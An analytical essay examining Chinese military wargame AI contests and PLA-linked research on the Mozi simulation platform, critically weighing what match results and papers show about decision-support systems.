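In wargames, plan A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, so beating one strong team does not guarantee a win over the next. Yin and colleagues point out that ordinary rating systems, which give each player a single number, handle such cycles badly. An agent with one excellent plan might win every game of a short match and then lose to weaker players who have studied it.

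Familiar scenarios also favour the machine. One rule-based agent in the survey, the Information Engineering University's 微风 ("Breeze"), had a different set of tactics for each scenario. This is a sensible way to win a contest, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle an unfamiliar coastline or a new missile. Four years after Prophet's victories, Yin and colleagues at the institute that built it judged that some agents had reached professional level in particular scenarios, but that AI was still some way from a general breakthrough against human players.

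An AI agent can win games by being faster than human players, even if its judgement is no better. If a battle needs 3,000 decisions in two and a half hours of real time, a team has to make one every three seconds. An agent can do that for every unit on the map, while three people with mice will leave some units idle. Quick reactions also matter in war, but real headquarters have to cope with broken radios and late reports, whereas every unit in the game receives its orders. To separate speed from planning, organisers could limit the agent to as many orders per minute as a human team can give.

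The Institute of Automation assessed AlphaWar, a later agent trained on human games and self-play, on more than its score. It asked players and experts to rate the agent's use of weapons and terrain, coordination, strategy and reaction speed. In 2020 matches against professional-level players, AlphaWar also passed what Yin and colleagues call a Turing test, meaning that it could pass for a human player. This is evidence of a natural style of play, which is useful in a training opponent, but it doesn't show how strong a player AlphaWar is.

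Some descriptions of these agents go well beyond the match records. 張 presents War Skull and Prophet as decision systems that greatly shorten the PLA's command cycle and can work out where Taiwan's navy has hidden its forces. Winning a contest requires some skill at guessing where an opponent's units are, but the game's designers wrote the rules for what sensors can detect, and no reported match tested either agent on real sensor data.

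The contest has since given more room to teams that combine people and machines. Wu Keyu (吴克宇) of the National University of Defense Technology argued in the state television report that operational planning must not exclude people, and that future systems should closely integrate people and machines. At the 2025 final, a student team from Beijing University of Chemical Technology won the event for mixed teams using large AI models supplemented with specialist knowledge. It was the university's second title in that event in three years, so the students and their adviser were clearly good at it. It is harder to tell how much the models contributed. The simplest test would be to have the same students play the same scenarios without them.

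## PLA-linked research with Mozi and what analysts infer from it

Outside the contests, Chinese researchers use wargames to train agents for particular military tasks and to build aids for human players. American and Taiwanese analysts see this work as a route to decision-support systems, software that helps a commander assess a situation or compare courses of action. But the papers mostly describe programs that handle narrow tasks inside a simulation, and only some of them use Mozi.

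### A submarine and two tethered drones

In a paper on cooperation between underwater vehicles, Yin An (2024) used Mozi to train a simulated submarine to reach a firing position against an enemy vessel. Two underwater drones, attached to the submarine by cable, had to keep formation with it. Yin An is a senior engineer at the China Ship Development and Design Center in Wuhan, which is not a PLA academy, and is not the Yin of the wargame AI survey. An unnamed government ministry or commission funded the work.

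Yin An writes that earlier research on underwater vehicles mostly used Matlab, a mathematical software package, to study separate problems such as navigation or detection. Mozi combined weapon models, a scenario editor, a display and an interface for AI code. It also included two example learning agents, one for a warship hunting submarines with a helicopter and one for a drone penetrating defences. Each example had only one learning agent, but the submarine and its drones needed three.

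The design separates fixed rules from decisions that depend on the situation. A knowledge graph, which is a database of facts and the links between them, supplies the cable's length, the minimum safe distance and the weapon's firing range and angle. The program uses the weapon's limits to calculate where the submarine should go, and the learning agents decide how to get there. At each step, the submarine's agent receives four numbers:

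(x_red − x_blue, y_red − y_blue, vx_red − vx_blue, vy_red − vy_blue)

The submarine agent receives four numbers for its position and velocity relative to the enemy on a flat map. Each drone agent receives the same four measurements, but relative to the submarine. The agents respond with a speed along each axis and never change depth.

Training three agents together is difficult because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Yin An used a method called MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which gives each vehicle one network to choose moves and another to evaluate them. During training, the evaluating networks receive every vehicle's observations and actions, so they can distinguish one drone's mistake from its partner's. After training, each vehicle chooses its moves using only its own observations.

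The submarine earns 5 points for reaching the firing position and 1 point for each step that brings it closer. If it comes too near the enemy, it loses 5 points and the round ends. These rewards could favour a slow approach, since a submarine that arrives on its tenth step earns 14 points and one that arrives on its fourth earns 8. Yin An sets a threshold for what counts as getting closer, which might prevent this, but does not give its value.

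Yin An's evidence is two track plots, one from early in training and one from later. In the later plot, the submarine moves into position and the drones form the intended triangle. The paper gives no success rate and does not compare the agents with any other method. It therefore shows that Mozi, the knowledge graph and the learning code can work together, but not how often the submarine succeeds or whether a simple steering rule would do as well.

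The agents also receive the enemy's position and velocity, so they don't have to find the other vessel, which is the hardest part of submarine warfare. Yin An concludes that Mozi needs a more capable opponent and more realistic models of water conditions, the seabed and sensors.

### A carrier-group agent with a Huashu co-author

Huashu was directly involved in another project. In *A New Intelligent Decision-Making Method for Air-Sea Joint Operation*, Song, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to command an aircraft carrier, its escorts and its aircraft against an identical force. The team came from the Beijing Institute of Electronic System Engineering, Huashu Defense and Harbin Institute of Technology, a civilian university. Zhou Guojin of Huashu gave advice and technical support for designing and training the agent.

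The paper refers to a "simulation deduction platform" and never names Mozi. It takes its rules from the fourth national contest, held in 2020, which used only Future Commander. A Huashu employee co-wrote the paper, so the software was very probably Huashu's, but the edition is unknown.

The agent first learned to imitate recorded play by expert rule-based programs, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Its training method was a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each round of training can change an agent's behaviour. PPO compares the new and old probabilities of an action through the ratio

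r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

where s is the situation and a the action. It multiplies this ratio by the action's advantage A, which is positive if the action turned out better than average and negative if it turned out worse. Standard PPO caps the credit for good actions but leaves the penalty for bad ones without an upper limit. If A is −1 and r is 10, the penalty is 10, and a few such cases can destabilise training. Song and colleagues added a cap on the ratio. With a cap of 3, for example, the penalty would be 3.

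They also changed how the agent chose its practice opponents. Half were the past versions that had performed best, and half were those whose training games had produced the most varied data. The team then tested the agent in more than 1,000 games against 50 rule-based programs. The table gives per-game averages for the agent, two versions with a narrower choice of practice opponents, and two rule-based players.

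| Player | Win rate | Own fighters lost | Own ships lost | Enemy units destroyed | Enemy ships destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, mixed practice opponents | 97% | 3.30 | 0.01 | 15.37 | 0.96 |
| Agent, strongest opponents only | 90% | 3.50 | 0.05 | 15.12 | 0.60 |
| Agent, most varied opponents only | 84% | 3.59 | 0.12 | 13.90 | 0.40 |
| Air-to-air rules | 79% | 2.60 | 0.21 | 13.48 | 0.00 |
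| Joint air-defence rules | 0% | 3.59 | 1.02 | 9.06 | 0.00 |

The 18-point lead over the air-to-air rules is too large to be luck, because each win rate has a standard error of about one point or less over 1,000 games. The choice of baseline matters more, because neither rule-based player sank any ships on average, so each handled only part of a task that included attacking a carrier group. A program with rules for both air combat and attacks on ships would have been a fairer test of what learning added.

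The agent's contest record is less clear. Song and colleagues report a 97% win rate in their abstract, from more than 100 rounds against algorithms and people, but describe a complete victory in their results section. The 97% may come from the simulation test, where the same figure appears. They don't give separate results for human and program opponents in either place. War Skull reportedly won the machine-against-machine event at the same contest, so Song's agent probably played in a different event, called a "special event" in the Chinese abstract.

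Even if the result is accurate, it covers only one kind of battle between equal forces. The agent learned to dodge missiles, release decoys and fly around enemy fighters, which are useful skills for a simulated opponent. The paper does not test whether the agent's choices would help an officer plan an operation.

### Aids for wargame players

Research by Chen, Zhao and Ji (2024), all at the PLA's Naval Aviation University in Yantai, comes closer to decision support. *Research on a rapid military decision-making framework for wargame* proposes a program that suggests and evaluates plans before or during a game. The abstract does not name the wargame, so it does not establish a link to Mozi.

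The researchers argue that faster and more realistic games leave players too little time to direct every unit. Their program represents the battle as three grids, for land, sea and air, and uses a heat map to show where each unit can do damage. It then assigns tasks with a bundle algorithm, in which each unit bids for the tasks it could do best and the units settle conflicts by comparing bids. The program uses quick simulations to improve the resulting plans.

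A coarse grid is faster to use but can leave out gaps in radar cover that the full game represents. A route that looks safe on the grid may therefore cross such a gap, or miss one that would have been useful. Testing whether the aid improves players' decisions would require them to play some games with it and some without. The abstract reports no such comparison.

Researchers can also use recorded games to train programs that predict who will win. *An Interpretable Wargame Situation Prediction Method Based on Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, WarGraph, built at Chongqing University and the Institute of Automation. The researchers trained it on 108 land battles played in 2021 on Miaosuan, a different platform from Mozi. WarGraph represents units and terrain as a network, with links for relationships such as who can see or shoot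 whom, and tracks how those links change during the game.

WarGraph predicted the winner correctly in 90.91% of its test games, about nine points better than the next-best models. Nearly all the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/22, so the test set probably contained 22 games. If so, WarGraph got 20 right and the next-best models got 18. That difference is too small to show that WarGraph is better, especially since its accuracy varied with the training settings.

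Of the papers here, only Yin An's and the carrier-strike study name Mozi, and neither came from a PLA academy. War Skull is better evidence that a PLA academy has worked with Huashu's software, because it very likely played on that software in the national contest.

### From games to real command

Analysts' inferences from wargames to real command begin with military education. *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory*, a 2021 report by Elsa Kania and Ian Burns McCaslin for the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, describes how the PLA expanded computer wargaming in officer education, especially at its National Defense University. The PLA hoped to correct old weaknesses in command decision-making without the expense of large exercises. Together with the state television report on the 2025 pilots, this is good evidence that the PLA uses wargames in teaching, but not that it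 uses Mozi in particular.

The use of games to produce data and test agents is also well documented. WarGraph learned from recorded matches, and Song's agent learned from records of rule-based play. Huashu's Python package for Mozi is meant for this kind of research, and HSFW lists tactics, effectiveness evaluation and intelligent opponents among its uses.

Turning game agents into aids for commanders remains largely an aspiration. Kania and McCaslin write that human-machine matches could improve planning and decision-support systems for joint operations. They add that some PLA scientists and strategists hope AI will become powerful enough to help with command in a future war. 謝 (2021) explains in *From Chess to Warfighting* that researchers start with games because there is little reason to trust AI with military decisions if it cannot gain an advantage in a realistic computer wargame.

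Success in a wargame is therefore a minimum requirement. A working decision aid would also have to handle late and contradictory reports, and officers would need some way to judge its advice. An agent that wins games through rapid clicks may not help a commander who has six hours to choose between two plans.

Two American papers from 2024 probably base their descriptions of Mozi on the same report, so they should not count as separate confirmation that the PLA uses it. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, write that China has begun using Mozi in training and education, and that the platform can create and train AI agents. They cite Kania and McCaslin for every sentence about Mozi. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) has a nearly identical passage, also with a single reference for all its claims about the system, and the shared wording and examples suggest a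 common source.

The executive summary of the ISW report discusses PLA wargaming as a whole without naming Mozi. Its cautious language about decision support therefore concerns a broad research effort, and applying it to one company's product requires a further inference. Huashu's package and Yin An's paper independently confirm the narrower claim that researchers can train agents on Mozi.

Researchers may also choose Mozi for convenience. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a systematic review, found that suitable military simulators are scarce and that most lack a way to connect with a learning agent. Researchers either accept an existing simulator's faults or spend much of their effort building a new one. Mozi already has this connection, so an engineer might use it simply to finish a paper, with no plan for a headquarters to use the result.

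Analysts also cite *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 report by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Black and Darken cite it on the AlphaWar agent and the PLA's lack of combat experience. 謝 cites it alongside a rumour that the PLA is using wargame AI to find the best plan for attacking Taiwan. 謝 was cautious about the rumour, and had written in 2021 that online reports of an AI wargame of an invasion of Taiwan might be exaggerated. None of them cites CSET for anything about Mozi or Huashu.

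### The dispute over training data

謝 doubts that Chinese wargame agents have good enough data to learn from. The United States can draw on records from wars and large live exercises, whereas the PLA has very little combat experience. 謝 argues that the national contests are partly a way to collect substitute data, but that open competitions may contain many mistakes in their scenario setups. An agent trained on this data could therefore produce flawed results.

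If a game overstates how often missiles hit, an agent trained in it can learn to fire too few. Suppose the game gives each missile a 50% chance of getting through and hitting a ship. A salvo of four then scores at least one hit 94% of the time, and an agent will learn that four are enough. If the real chance is 10%, the same salvo succeeds only 34% of the time, and it would take 27 missiles to match the game's result.

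謝's main example is the carrier-strike scenario, which came from the university with the best early contest record. If 謝's criticism of it is right, skill at a wargame does not guarantee a sound scenario. The example is weaker evidence about contest data, because the study was a research project, not a contest match. If contest designers balance the two sides' forces, as they did for the 2024 final, an agent trained on those games would get little training in the lopsided battles that commanders try to arrange.

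Self-play avoids some of these problems. An agent that plays against itself does not need thousands of human games, so poor moves by students matter less. But it still depends on the scenario, the weapons data and the adjudication rules. If a simulated missile was more accurate than the real one, Song's agent could not discover the error, even though it could discover tactics that its rule-based teachers never used.

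謝 also worries that Chinese companies try to solve every simulation problem with one product, while the US military can choose among more than a hundred models, covering everything from single weapons to whole campaigns. Yin An's experience supports this criticism. Mozi covers air, sea and land, but an engineer who used it for submarines found that it represented the underwater environment in too little detail.

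Combat experience is also only a partial remedy. By 謝's own account, the US military returned to traditional wargaming in the late 1970s because its operations research had failed in Vietnam, despite years of data from the war. No country has records of a modern battle between large navies armed with hypersonic missiles. American data from Iraq or Afghanistan would be more useful for modeling logistics or air support than an attack on a carrier group.

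The case for simulation is strongest where the PLA lacks experience. Kania and McCaslin describe a cycle in which units test the lessons of wargames in field exercises and use the results to improve the next games. Opposing forces that imitate the United States and its allies make those exercises more demanding. The exercises can expose a bad assumption without a war, for instance if a unit takes 40 minutes to prepare a launch that takes ten in the game. The value of this check depends on how accurate the imitation is, however, and Kania and McCaslin found that the PLA had developed its opposing forces in a fragmented way, with problems of coordination and common standards.

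Even with wrong loss figures, a wargame can reveal that a plan fails whenever one airfield closes. Recommending one plan over another requires more accuracy. If plan A wins 60% of simulated battles and plan B wins 55%, a modest error in the missile data could reverse the order. The recommendation is much safer if A wins under every plausible set of data.

張 recommends that Taiwan's navy develop ways to contaminate the data behind the PLA's AI and to deceive the AI with false tactical signs. Contamination requires access to data the system learns from, such as records of real exercises or ship movements. An agent trained entirely inside a closed simulation would not give Taiwan that access during training. Deception could still work later, once the agent had to rely on reports from real sensors.
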